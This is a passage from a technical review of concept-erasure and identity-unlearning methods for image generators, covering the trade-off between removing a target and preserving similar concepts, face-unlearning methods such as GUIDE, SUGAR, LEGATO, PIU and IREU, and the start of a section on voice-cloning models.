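In an invented example, L is 0.05, so moving an activation by one unit changes the probability of a horse by at most five percentage points. To cut the probability from 100% to 10%, the edit has to move the activation by at least 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 units. If κ is 0.6, prompts for other concepts move by at least 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 units on average. If κ is 0.2, the minimum drops to 3.6. If the developer accepts a leak rate of 50% instead of 10%, the minimum for κ = 0.6 drops from 10.8 units to 6. As long as the concepts overlap, no edit can have both ε = 0 and γ = 0.

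### How well the assumptions hold

The last step of the proof changes what κ measures. By definition, κ is the share of the horse region that other concepts occupy. The proof needs the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the horse region, and Wang and colleagues simply assume that this is at least κ. That seems unlikely if the other concepts include everything a model can draw, because mares and ponies may cover most of the horse region but are a tiny fraction of all possible subjects. The bound is more believable for close neighbours, which are also what the experiments measure.

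Wang and colleagues tested smoothness by comparing hundreds of pairs of prompts, and no pair gave an L above 0.174. With a leak rate of 5%, this means an edit has to move the target's activations by at least 5.5 units. The six methods they checked are consistent with this minimum, moving the activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units. However, they measured L by comparing different prompts in the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the same prompt before and after an edit. An edit to later layers could in principle remove the horse while moving the measured activations very little.

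The same measurements support the idea that erasing a concept also moves similar ones. TRUST retrains only the neurons most associated with the target. It moved horse prompts by 15.8 units, pony, donkey and deer prompts by 8.8, and castle and car prompts by 3.1. All six methods moved the similar animals at least as far as the unrelated concepts, though the difference for SalUn was only 0.9 units.

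A bigger problem is that γ measures damage in activations, while users care about pictures. Smoothness guarantees that a small movement in activations has a small effect on the picture, but a large movement may also have little effect. When Wang and colleagues erased dogs, ESD moved the neighbouring breeds' activations by 235 units and STEREO moved them by 257. (These figures are much larger than the earlier ones because they come from another layer and use no averaging.) Despite the similar distances, ESD kept 93.5% of the model's ability to draw those neighbours and STEREO kept 1.8%. For castles, ESD moved the neighbours further than STEREO did and still preserved them much better. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an edit that removes the target completely and leaves every neighbour looking right.

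The definition of ε is also very strict because it covers every possible prompt. If one adversarial prompt always produces the target, ε is 1 and the bound, applied literally, requires no damage.

### The experiment on thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They tested each edited model with prompts that named the target and with indirect prompts that gave only its usual context, such as a jockey at a racetrack for horses. The indirect prompts used words that often appear with the target in captions from a large training dataset. Other prompts named similar concepts or unrelated ones, such as a cactus. They used CLIP to sort the pictures into 65 categories.

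The "neighbours kept" score compares the edited model with the original. If CLIP recognised 80% of the original model's ponies and 40% of the edited model's, the score for ponies is 50%. Here are nine of the thirteen methods, averaged over the targets:

| Method | Target absent when named (%) | Leak on indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
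| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method averaged both above 90% on erasing the target concept and above 80% on preserving similar concepts. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings before generating each image, preserved most similar concepts but still produced the erased concept on about a quarter of indirect prompts. STEREO did so on only 3.5% of indirect prompts, but it preserved only 18.0% of similar concepts.

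Comparing only SEOT and STEREO makes the trade-off look harsher than it is. RECE, which extends UCE by searching for embeddings that bring the target back, leaked slightly less than STEREO and kept three times as many neighbours. So did SLD, which steers each picture away from the target as it forms. So most of STEREO's damage wasn't necessary for a low leak rate on these prompts. It may be needed for protection against adversarial embeddings, STEREO's main strength, but this experiment didn't include any.

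STEREO's results do get worse as overlap increases:

| Target | κ | Neighbours kept by STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 |

The order is as Wang and colleagues predicted, but the sizes don't follow κ closely. Between castle and cat, κ nearly triples but retention falls by only four points. AdvUnlearn erased castles completely when the prompt named them and kept 83.1% of their neighbours, so STEREO's 31.96% is far below what was possible. Castles were also an easy test for leakage, because the indirect prompts produced a castle only 9.5% of the time before erasure.

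Wang and colleagues also tested four of the methods on five targets whose overlap (κ) falls between that of castles and cats: snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Average retention fell steadily as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. In these tests, the choice of method mattered much more than the choice of target. κ may still be useful as a warning before erasure. The only individual results they report with more than 90% erasure and more than 80% retention were for castles and snakes, the two targets with the least overlap.

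They also test the bound more directly, and find that the distance STEREO moved neighbours' activations was almost proportional to κ. This result is less convincing because they measured the movement in one layer and took κ from another. In the layer where they measured movement, castles have a slightly higher κ than cats (0.39 against 0.36), yet STEREO moved the activations of the cats' neighbours three times as far.

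### SDXL and FLUX

On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, on three targets. It kept 90.9% of neighbours for cats (κ = 0.65), 85.0% for castles (κ = 0.72) and 77.1% for dogs (κ = 0.92), so the share kept again fell as κ rose. But κ for castles was only 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a developer would have to measure overlap again for each model.

FLUX has no comparable cross-attention layer. A substitute measure gave values close to 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots, so it couldn't distinguish related concepts from unrelated ones. The damage was still clear after ESD erased dogs, cats or castles, as the model kept between 35.6% and 40.5% of related concepts but more than 95% of unrelated ones.

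For dogs, ESD's erasure was about equally strong on all three models, at 75% to 78%, but the share of similar concepts it preserved fell from 93.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 77.1% on SDXL and 35.6% on FLUX. The versions of ESD also differed, so the change of model may not explain the whole decline. Still, the decline is a reason to doubt that good retention on Stable Diffusion 1.4 will carry over to newer models.

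### From animals to faces

All of these targets are objects, and Wang and colleagues say they did not test identities, so applying the bound to people is an inference.

It is reasonable to expect that erasing one person will also damage a model's images of similar people, since portraits have a lot in common and shared first names can add to the overlap. The evidence from Wei and colleagues' benchmark is mixed. ESD damaged similar celebrities more than random ones, but MACE affected both groups almost equally.

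Researchers could estimate κ for Bill Clinton in the same way as for horses, using prompts that name him and prompts that name other politicians. But the activation is an average over the whole picture, so two politicians might seem to overlap because both wear suits and stand at lecterns. The estimate also counts points as overlapping when they are merely close, although two people can share most of their facial structure without the model confusing them. The proof requires more than closeness, because an edit only has to move another person's prompt if that prompt would have produced a face the recogniser takes for Clinton's.

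This leaves room for a method that finds what distinguishes one face from others and removes only that.

### Erasing only what is particular to a person

AdaVD, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, works on the values in cross-attention, which carry the visual content that each word contributes. It leaves the weights alone and changes each value while the picture is forming. If v is a value from the user's prompt and t is the corresponding value for the erased name, AdaVD replaces v with

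v − g · (t·v / t·t) t

The fraction measures how much of t is present in v, and the formula subtracts that amount. The gate, g, opens when v and t point in similar directions, so most words pass through with little change.

The problem is that t contains more than one person's identity. Bruce Lee's value also carries information that any face needs. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, therefore subtract along a different direction. Their method, CARE, collects the values of a few other people, called anchors, as the rows of a matrix B. With M anchors, the new direction is

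d = (BᵀB / M + λI)⁻¹ t

The matrix BᵀB / M is large in directions where the anchors have large values. Inverting it makes those directions count for less, so d mostly contains what sets the target apart. The constant λ controls how strongly the method protects the shared part. (The CARE paper calls it γ, but it has nothing to do with the preservation error.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a value has only two numbers, one for "face in general" and one for "Bruce Lee in particular". Lee is (3, 1), while Tom Cruise and all the anchors are (3, 0). With the gate fully open, AdaVD turns Lee into (0, 0) and Cruise into (0.3, −0.9), which removes most of Cruise's face. In practice, the gate would spare Cruise some of this damage. With λ = 0.2, CARE's direction is about (0.33, 5). It turns Lee into (2.92, −0.19) and Cruise into (2.99, −0.19), so both keep a general face and Lee loses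 what made him recognisable.

Upman and colleagues tested CARE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column below gives the CLIP score for pictures of Bruce Lee, where a lower score means a weaker match to his name. The other columns give FIDs for people the model should still draw.

| Method | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Marilyn Monroe, FID | Melania Trump, FID | Anne Hathaway, FID | Tom Cruise, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
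| Original model | 30.77 | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 25.04 | 74.80 | 68.83 | 75.05 | 71.20 |
| AdaVD | 20.67 | 6.68 | 5.08 | 6.39 | 13.11 |
| CARE | 18.42 | 3.29 | 4.37 | 5.07 | 5.89 |

CARE changed images of all four people less than AdaVD did, and its FID for Cruise was less than half of AdaVD's. Upman and colleagues also erased Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump in separate tests. Across the three erasures, CARE had the lower FID in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Anne Hathaway when Melania Trump was erased, where FID was 6.85 with CARE and 6.52 with AdaVD.

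They copied the other methods' scores from earlier work, but a smaller test of their own gave a similar result for AdaVD and Cruise. A more important limitation is that they didn't use a face recogniser, so it is unclear how often Lee remained recognisable. FIDs as low as CARE's suggest that pictures of other people barely changed. MACE's high FIDs are harder to interpret, because a new picture of Cruise can differ a lot from the old one and still look like him.

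CARE doesn't lower κ, which depends only on the original model. It avoids some unnecessary damage, so it may come closer to the minimum, but the results don't show damage below that minimum. When Upman and colleagues reduced λ to 0.1 to protect the shared part more strongly, Lee's CLIP score rose back to 30.01, almost as if they hadn't erased him. Anchors related to Lee also weakened the erasure, giving a score of 22.88, compared with 17.19 for the usual anchors. If the anchors share too much with the target, little is left that the method can safely remove. The overlap argument predicts this kind of trade-off, which here involves faces.

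The tests also don't show that the leak rate is low. Upman and colleagues report no results for descriptions or adversarial prompts, and a gate that compares values with those of an erased name may stay closed when a prompt produces the person's face without using the name.

### Erasing one of two people in a picture

A prompt can also name the target and someone else together. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) presents GLoCE, a method designed for this case. It adds a small module that works on the image's embeddings, with a gate that opens only where the target appears. Maps in the paper show the gate picking out the target's part of the picture across several layers and denoising steps.

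Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that GLoCE could still weaken similar concepts, such as other dog breeds. Their method, NLCE, starts by looking for the target's neighbours among the titles of Wikipedia articles. For Bill Clinton, it found Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden and Barack Obama, among others. It then edits the key and value matrices with

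P = I − βP_target + γP_neighbours P_target

P_target picks out the directions associated with Clinton's name, and P_neighbours those associated with his neighbours. The first part of the formula removes Clinton's directions, and the last part puts back what they share with the neighbours. The constants β and γ set the strength of each part. This γ is again unrelated to the preservation error.

NLCE then runs the network twice at each denoising step to suppress what remains of the target. The first run finds the patches that still attend to words carrying traces of Clinton. The second run reduces that attention and sets a patch's internal features to zero where the traces are strong enough.

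For the celebrity test, Shi and colleagues erased Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk and Bill Clinton, one at a time. They used 150 prompts for each, all pairing the target with another celebrity. These are the average recognition rates from the GIPHY classifier:

| Method | Target recognised (%) | Other person recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 10.4 | 54.9 |
| UCE | 0.7 | 57.8 |
| MACE | 6.0 | 71.3 |
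| AdaVD | 0.0 | 79.6 |
| SLD | 2.0 | 93.3 |
| NLCE | 0.4 | 94.7 |
| GLoCE | 0.7 | 95.1 |

GLoCE and NLCE almost always removed the right person and kept the other. The difference between them is too small to matter, especially since NLCE's scores match the best of four settings that Shi and colleagues tried on the same three celebrities. SLD did nearly as well without searching for neighbours.

This test provides little evidence about people who look alike, because the other celebrity was chosen at random. A method can succeed by finding where Clinton is in the picture, without distinguishing his features from those of a similar face. Success on this test also isn't an exception to the bound, which applies to prompts for other concepts, because every prompt here names the target.

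The dog breeds are a better test of similarity. When Shi and colleagues erased ten breeds at once, NLCE kept 91.9% of the others, compared with 78.3% for GLoCE and 1.5% for MACE. But the erased breeds were still recognisable in 26.8% of NLCE's pictures and 78.0% of GLoCE's, while MACE almost eliminated them. NLCE is a much better compromise, but it still gives up some erasure to protect similar breeds. An adversarial attack succeeded against it 29.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% for RECE, though Shi and colleagues don't say which concept they used.

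NLCE failed to erase one of the ten breeds, the chow, when given only the word "Chow". Its search for neighbours returned the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's and several people with similar-sounding names. Adding "dog breed" to the name produced sensible neighbours. The same problem could arise when erasing a person who shares a name with others.

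## Unlearning a face the model has no name for

All the methods so far need a name. If an image model hasn't learned a schoolteacher's name, the risk to her comes from uploaded photographs, which commercial tools such as Meta's Muse Image accept. If she asks a developer to prevent this, she can supply only another photograph. The developer then has to change the model so that it no longer reproduces her from that photograph or any other, but still reproduces everyone else.

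"Unlearning" is a loose word for this task, since the model's training data may not have included any images of the person. The developer has to make an exception to the model's general ability to generate faces, one that covers a single person's face from every angle and in every light.

### Faces as lists of numbers

Much of the research uses EG3D, a face generator that takes no text. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture in one pass instead of by gradually removing noise. Every code gives a face, and nearby codes give similar faces. A separate inversion network takes a photograph and estimates the code from which EG3D will redraw that face. This works even for people who were not in the training data, a collection of face photographs called FFHQ.

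Because EG3D takes no words, methods such as MACE and UCE have nothing to edit in it. Some diffusion models do use words, but the words don't identify anyone. Arc2Face, which is built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, always uses the prompt "photo of a … person" and fills the gap with a face embedding. The embedding comes from ArcFace, a face recogniser that turns a photograph into 512 numbers. ArcFace is trained to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person and different embeddings for different people, so the embedding describes who someone is much more than how they are posed. The words in the prompt are the same for everybody, so weakening the link between "person" and a face would affect everybody.

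### GUIDE and the face beyond the average

*Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt at this task. Its method, GUIDE, needs a single photograph of the person. The inversion network finds the photograph's code, w, and GUIDE retrains EG3D's main network so that w produces someone else's face.

An obvious substitute is the face at the average code, w̄. Seo and colleagues used it as their baseline but noted a flaw: if a person's code is already close to the average, the average face may still look like them. GUIDE therefore carries on past the average and out the other side, to

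w_t = w̄ − 30 · (w − w̄) / ‖w − w̄‖

The fraction is an arrow of length one that points from the average towards the person. Suppose codes had only two numbers and the average was (0, 0). The replacement for someone at (5, 0) would be (−30, 0), which is 35 units away from them, while the average is 5 units away.

The training combines three losses. The first makes the new generator's face at w match the old generator's face at w_t in internal features, general appearance and identity, as measured by a face recogniser. The second does the same for random codes within 15 units of w, because another photograph of the same person will have a slightly different code. The third penalises changes to faces at random codes elsewhere.

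To measure forgetting, Seo and colleagues compared the faces the generator produced from the same code before and after the edit. They used people from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs that EG3D had not been trained on. Similarity was 0.12 with the average face as the replacement and 0.02 with the more distant face, but the more distant face also raised FID against the original generator's pictures from 9.5 to 13.0. The complete method scored 0.03 for similarity and 7.9 for FID, so the third loss undid the extra damage and barely weakened the forgetting.

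### SUGAR and long lists of people

A developer who offers this service will get more than one request. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *SUGAR* that as GUIDE was given more people to unlearn, the faces it was supposed to preserve drifted towards a common, average-looking face.

SUGAR learns a different replacement for each person. A small network, T, takes the direction from the average to the person and returns a new direction, which takes the place of (w − w̄) in GUIDE's formula. To train T, Nguyen and colleagues minimise

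feature difference − perceptual difference − identity difference

with a weight on each term. The first term keeps the replacement's underlying structure close to the original, which makes it a plausible face. The other two reward it for looking like somebody else.

The generator then learns to draw the replacement at the person's code and at codes nearby. To protect other people, SUGAR estimates how much each weight in the generator matters for faces around the forgotten ones and adds the penalty

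½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's original value and Fᵢ is its estimated importance, so important weights are expensive to move.

The table shows similarity before and after the edit for people from FFHQ. A perfect method would score close to 0 for forgotten people and 1 for retained people.

| People forgotten | GUIDE, forgotten | SUGAR, forgotten | GUIDE, retained | SUGAR, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
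| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

According to the recogniser, SUGAR forgets less than GUIDE but retains much more. The paper claims an improvement of up to 700% in retention, but that average depends almost entirely on the last row, where GUIDE's score is close to zero. SUGAR's retention scores are not especially good either. After forgetting one person, it redrew other people with a similarity of only 0.57 to their earlier pictures.

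GUIDE's scores on retained faces show damage that FID can miss. Seo and colleagues' low FID suggested that GUIDE barely changed other faces, but this test showed large changes after a single request. The tests used different retained faces, which probably explains part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues found that faces generated from random codes changed less than faces from the same collection as the forgotten person.

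They also showed participants a photograph and five generated faces, and asked them to pick the face that showed the same person or answer "none of the above". Participants recognised retained people in 86% of SUGAR's pictures and 1.9% of GUIDE's. For forgotten people, the two methods did about equally well, and between 80% and 100% of participants failed to find the match. The study covered 20 forgotten and 20 retained people, with six or seven answers per question on average, according to the supplement to the final version of *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to establish the difference for retained people, but not to say much about any individual.

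The supplement extends the lists to 100 and 200 people. With 200 people forgotten, SUGAR scored 0.28 for forgotten people and 0.41 for retained ones, while GUIDE scored 0.05 and 0.10. When requests arrived in four batches of two people, SUGAR's retained score stayed between 0.56 and 0.62, while GUIDE's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Forgetting 50 people at once took SUGAR about four hours, compared with six for GUIDE.

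An experiment that removed parts of SUGAR suggests that most of the benefit comes from the choice of replacement. Removing the penalty on important weights barely changed the retained score, which went from 0.59 to 0.58. Using the average face instead of the learned replacements lowered the retained score to 0.32, although it also made the forgotten people harder to recognise, with a score of 0.05 instead of 0.35.

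Nguyen and colleagues mostly show example images for other photographs of the same person, but they report scores for edited photographs of five people the model was made to forget. SUGAR's similarity score was 0.30 for the unedited photographs, 0.28 with glasses added and 0.34 with a tattoo added, so neither edit restored the forgotten face. But editing the same photographs is an easier test than using a new picture taken years later.

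### Whether the edit reveals who asked

Nguyen and colleagues also criticize GUIDE because it can reveal who asked to be forgotten. If a generator sends forgotten people to a single average face, anyone who uploads a photograph and gets that face back can tell that the person in it asked for removal. In their plot of the generator's internal features, forgotten people form a separate cluster under GUIDE but are mixed in with everyone else under SUGAR.

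The description of GUIDE is a little unfair, since GUIDE aims for a different point for each person. The supplement to *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (2024) shows varied replacement faces for four random people. The cluster suggests that those faces still have something in common, but Nguyen and colleagues base their argument on the plot and on measures of variety among the pictures. They don't report how often an attacker could pick out the forgotten people.

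SUGAR doesn't remove the risk if the original generator is public, because someone could run a photograph through both versions and see whether the face changed. This comparison would be harder to interpret with SUGAR because, when 50 people were forgotten, the retained faces changed nearly as much as the forgotten ones. A method that changed the retained faces less would make the forgotten people easier to spot.

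### LEGATO's continuous path

GUIDE and SUGAR both retrain EG3D's main network. *LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves it frozen and inserts small trainable modules between its stages, so it trains 1.5 million weights instead of 28 million. It uses the same replacement face as GUIDE and the same losses for forgetting and retaining.

The new idea is to treat forgetting as a movement along a smooth path. If h stands for the features that one stage passes to the next, the module nudges them four times:

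h ← h + 0.4 · f(h, t)

The function f gives the direction of movement at step t. This is a simple way of following a differential equation, and the modules are called neural ODEs (ordinary differential equations) for that reason. Chen and colleagues add a loss that penalises sudden changes of direction:

Σ ‖f(h_{t+1}, t+1) − f(h_t, t)‖²

They argue that a gradual path is less likely to disturb the rest of the generator than an abrupt jump.

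The most useful part of the paper is its test on other photographs of the same person. On CelebA-HQ, GUIDE's similarity was 0.02 for the photograph used in the edit but 0.23 for other photographs. LEGATO's figures were 0.00 and 0.18, so it also worked better on the photograph used in the edit than on others of the same person. LEGATO's FID was 6.1, against 7.4 for GUIDE.

Continuity itself seems to help only modestly. Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary LoRA-style add-on layers with the same number of weights. These scored 0.16 on other photographs, slightly better than LEGATO, with an FID of 7.1. Most of the improvement in forgetting over GUIDE therefore occurs with any small add-on, while the smooth path mainly helps preserve the generator's other pictures.

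Adjusting the step size (0.4 above) would be of little use to a developer who wanted the model to forget someone slightly more thoroughly, although the paper presents it as a way to control the strength of forgetting. The score on other photographs stayed at 0.18 for step sizes from 0.1 to 0.6. It fell only at 1.0, to 0.15, and by then FID had risen to 7.6.

With three people forgotten, LEGATO scored 0.20 on other photographs and GUIDE 0.47. This seems inconsistent with the SUGAR experiments, in which GUIDE forgot longer lists of people very thoroughly but failed to retain the others. The two groups may have handled multiple requests differently. Chen and colleagues also prove that forgetting several people this way causes no conflict, but their proof assumes that training changes the paths only in the regions that belong to forgotten people. A developer would need separate evidence that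 training stays within those regions.

### PIU and the fixed prompt

EG3D draws little besides faces, so Arc2Face is closer to the systems people now use. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted ESD's method to it. ESD starts from the estimate for a blank prompt, but in Arc2Face a blank still produces a generic face, and aiming for it made the pictures unstable. PIU puts another person, called the anchor, in place of the blank:

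old(z, anchor) − η[old(z, target) − old(z, anchor)]

The "target" and "anchor" inputs are now face embeddings in the fixed prompt, and η is 1 in the main test. A second loss has ten times the weight and keeps the estimates for other people's embeddings as they were.

To choose the anchor, Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues average each person's ArcFace embeddings and look for someone whose similarity to the target is about 0.2. A more similar anchor gives the model too little to change, while a very dissimilar one risks distorting the faces. By ArcFace's standards, a score of 0.2 is still fairly high for two different people, since in their data the most similar photograph of a different person typically scored only about 0.25.

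They also measured which cross-attention layers respond most differently to different people and retrained only those, about 4% of the model. In a smaller test, retraining the whole model cut the similarity for retained people to 0.29, compared with 0.71 when retraining only the selected layers.

For the main test, the researchers chose 50 people from CelebA-HQ, with a mix of race and gender, and tested the edit on one person at a time. Each person had about 15 photographs, and the researchers kept about a third of these out of the edit to use for scoring. The scores compare the generated faces with the person's average embedding.

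| Model | Forgotten person | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

SISS is a method for removing particular training images, and WID is an earlier method for removing identities. PIU matched WID at forgetting and did far less damage. Arc2Face takes its input from ArcFace, so a test with ArcFace alone could be circular, but a second recogniser, AdaFace, gave nearly the same scores.

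Replacing names with face embeddings was not enough to make UCE, a name-erasure method, work, even though the researchers searched for good settings. When they matched each generated face to the nearest person in the dataset, the people UCE was meant to forget were about as easy to identify as those it was meant to retain.

For the schoolteacher, PIU has two limitations that GUIDE doesn't. It used around ten photographs of each person instead of one. Arc2Face's training data also included CelebA-HQ, so the test doesn't show whether PIU can suppress someone who wasn't in that data.

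### IREU and the image encoder

*IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) modifies FastComposer. In that system, CLIP's image encoder turns an uploaded photograph into an embedding, which a diffusion model combines with a text prompt to draw the picture. IREU retrains only the encoder, so that the schoolteacher's photograph produces the wrong embedding and the diffusion model never receives her identity.

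A CLIP embedding also describes hair, lighting and background, so disturbing all of it would affect more than the identity. To find the positions that encode identity, Shi and colleagues use a face-swapping program to replace only the face in the target's photograph. If z is the embedding of the original photograph and z_swap the embedding after the swap, the difference Δ = z − z_swap should mostly reflect identity. IREU keeps the 40% of positions where the difference is largest. When the researchers repeated this with ten different swapped-in faces, the selected positions overlapped by 70% on average, compared with 40% expected by chance.

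The encoder then learns to turn the original photograph into

z + 100 · (M ⊙ Δ)

M is 1 at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere. The plus sign moves the embedding away from the swapped-in face, which therefore does not become the replacement. The factor of 100 moves the embedding very far, and nobody decides in advance whose face will appear. A second loss keeps other people's embeddings unchanged.

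The researchers compared IREU with BIA, a method that edits the diffusion model, and with a simple baseline that changes the whole embedding. The human column gives the share of judgements in which people thought pictures from before and after the edit showed the same person.

| Method, people forgotten | Photograph used | Other photographs | Human judgement | Retained, before v after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
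| BIA, one | 0.05 | 0.18 | 27.9% | 0.82 |
| Baseline, one | 0.03 | 0.16 | 8.3% | 0.51 |
| IREU, one | 0.01 | 0.15 | 7.0% | 0.85 |
| BIA, five | 0.15 | 0.32 | 59.0% | 0.65 |
| Baseline, five | 0.02 | 0.19 | 11.8% | 0.20 |
| IREU, five | 0.02 | 0.15 | 12.5% | 0.78 |

The baseline hides people about as well as IREU but severely degrades other people's faces once the list reaches five. IREU's selection of positions prevents most of that damage. IREU also works well on other photographs, though after unlearning five people, the target was still recognised in one in eight human judgements. Training grew from 1,000 updates for one person to 12,000 for five, which suggests the method may scale poorly to lists of hundreds.

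The method leaves the diffusion model unchanged, so the same encoder can be used in other systems. When Shi and colleagues used it in PhotoMaker without further training, the similarity between pictures generated before and after the edit was 0.14 for forgotten people and 0.84 for retained ones. A company that runs several generators with a common encoder could handle a request to forget someone once for all of them.

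### Putting the original component back

The same convenience makes the edit easy to undo. FastComposer's encoder began as a standard public version of CLIP, and a user who runs the system on their own computer can load that version again. Because the diffusion model never changed, the schoolteacher's likeness should then return in full. Shi and colleagues don't test this, but it follows from the design.

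LEGATO is at least as easy to reverse, because deleting its modules leaves the original EG3D. With PIU, a user would have to copy the old cross-attention layers back from the public release of Arc2Face. GUIDE and SUGAR change EG3D's whole main network but keep the parts on either side of it, so the original network still fits between them. Editing a larger share of the model does little to hinder reversal beyond making the user download a larger file.

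Like name erasure, these methods mainly help when a company runs the generator. Even there, someone might find an input that gets around the edit. Chen and colleagues tried adding random noise to the codes, and LEGATO still scored 0.17 on other photographs. But random noise is a weak test, because a serious attacker would search the edited generator for a new code that produces the old face, much as attackers search for embeddings that recover an erased name. The scores above don't measure resistance to that kind of search or to fine-tuning after the edit.

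### Which face should appear instead

Suppose the schoolteacher's request succeeds, and someone then uploads her photograph and asks for a degrading picture. The generator has to produce something.

The model could produce noise. Selective Amnesia, one of the methods in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, trains a model to do roughly this. When Nguyen and colleagues tried it on faces, the recogniser couldn't find a face to score in the forgotten people's pictures. But similarity for retained people also fell to 0.05, against 0.59 for SUGAR. The person who uploaded the photograph could also infer from the noise that the teacher is on the list. A company that doesn't mind revealing this could use a guard to refuse the request, without changing the generator.

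An average face looks more natural, but it may not be different enough. For one person in CelebA-HQ, Chen and colleagues varied how far the replacement face was from the average. With the average face itself, GUIDE's similarity on other photographs was 0.41. At 30 units beyond the average, it was 0.29. Going out to 60 units did not reduce it further, and FID kept rising. The problem is worse if the teacher has a fairly average face. And if everyone who asks gets the same replacement, that face becomes the telltale sign that Nguyen and colleagues warn about.

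Using another real person's face as the anchor solves the technical problem but raises an ethical one. PIU's anchors are real people from CelebA-HQ, and its sample pictures clearly shift towards them. The degrading picture of the teacher would instead resemble an actor who never agreed to stand in for her. PIU's second term pushes the result somewhat past the anchor, so it isn't an exact copy, but people might still recognise him. Other people's pictures can also start to resemble the anchor. Without the loss that protects other people, retained faces had an average similarity of 0.40 to the anchor, compared with 0.23 to their own originals. With the loss at its usual strength, similarity to the anchor was 0.02.

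The best choice is probably an invented face, different for each person who asks. SUGAR comes closest to this, but its replacements often keep the person's glasses, hair and skin colour, partly because a closer replacement does less damage to the generator. A recogniser may classify the result as a stranger while the teacher's pupils still take it for her, especially if the prompt puts her in front of a blackboard. An invented face can also resemble a real person by accident. A developer could at least compare each replacement with the photographs it already holds and discard any replacement that matches one, though this would miss resemblances to most private people.

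### Relatives and lookalikes

SUGAR's tests cover lists of up to 200 people and PIU's cover 50 separate edits, enough to show that these two methods work on more than a few lucky cases. There is less evidence for the other methods. IREU's tests cover forgetting one person or five, and LEGATO's supplement gives individual scores for only four people, with ten photographs of each. None of the results measures the effect on the forgotten person's relatives or on strangers who look like them.

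SUGAR's human study used lookalikes only as wrong answers. The four other faces in each question came from people who resembled the person in the photograph, which made the question harder. The study didn't test whether the generator could still draw those lookalikes properly after the edit.

A separate experiment in the SUGAR supplement suggests that it might not. Nguyen and colleagues took the code of a forgotten person and sampled new faces at increasing distances from it. Both GUIDE and SUGAR visibly shifted faces 35 or 40 units away towards the replacement, but hardly changed those 65 units away. These were artificial faces, and nobody has measured how far apart two sisters' codes usually are, but the codes of sisters who look alike are presumably closer than those of most strangers.

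This is hard to avoid, because the methods for EG3D change a whole neighbourhood of codes to catch other photographs of the same person. If the neighbourhood is too small, the schoolteacher's face returns when someone uploads a picture of her ten years younger, but a large one may include her sister, who could then no longer use the same service to make pictures of herself. Researchers could measure how often this happens by collecting photographs of siblings, making a generator unlearn one of each pair, and testing whether it can still draw the other.

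## Unlearning a speaker in voice-cloning models

A voice, like a face, can be copied without the person's name. Someone who wants to fake a recording of a schoolteacher needs only a short sample of her speech, not a model that knows her name. Zero-shot text-to-speech models, which need no training on the person they imitate, take the sample and a written sentence and produce the sentence in her voice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that three seconds of speech is enough, and was the first paper to try to make such a model forget particular speakers.

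They worked on VoiceBox, which represents speech as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. During training, part of a recording is hidden and the model fills the gap using the text and the sound on either side. The surrounding sound is the best clue to the missing voice, so the model learns to continue in that voice. To clone the teacher, a user supplies her recording as the surrounding sound and leaves a gap for the new sentence.

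VoiceBox fills the gap by flow matching, the technique that FLUX uses for images. Its loss is

‖m ⊙ [u − v(w, y, x)]‖²

Here w is partly noisy speech, y is the text and x is the part of the recording that remains audible. The model's estimate of the direction from noise to speech is v, the correct direction is u, and m restricts the comparison to the gap in the recording. Like EG3D, the model doesn't take a person's name as input, so there is no name to edit.

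### Why deleting the recordings doesn't work

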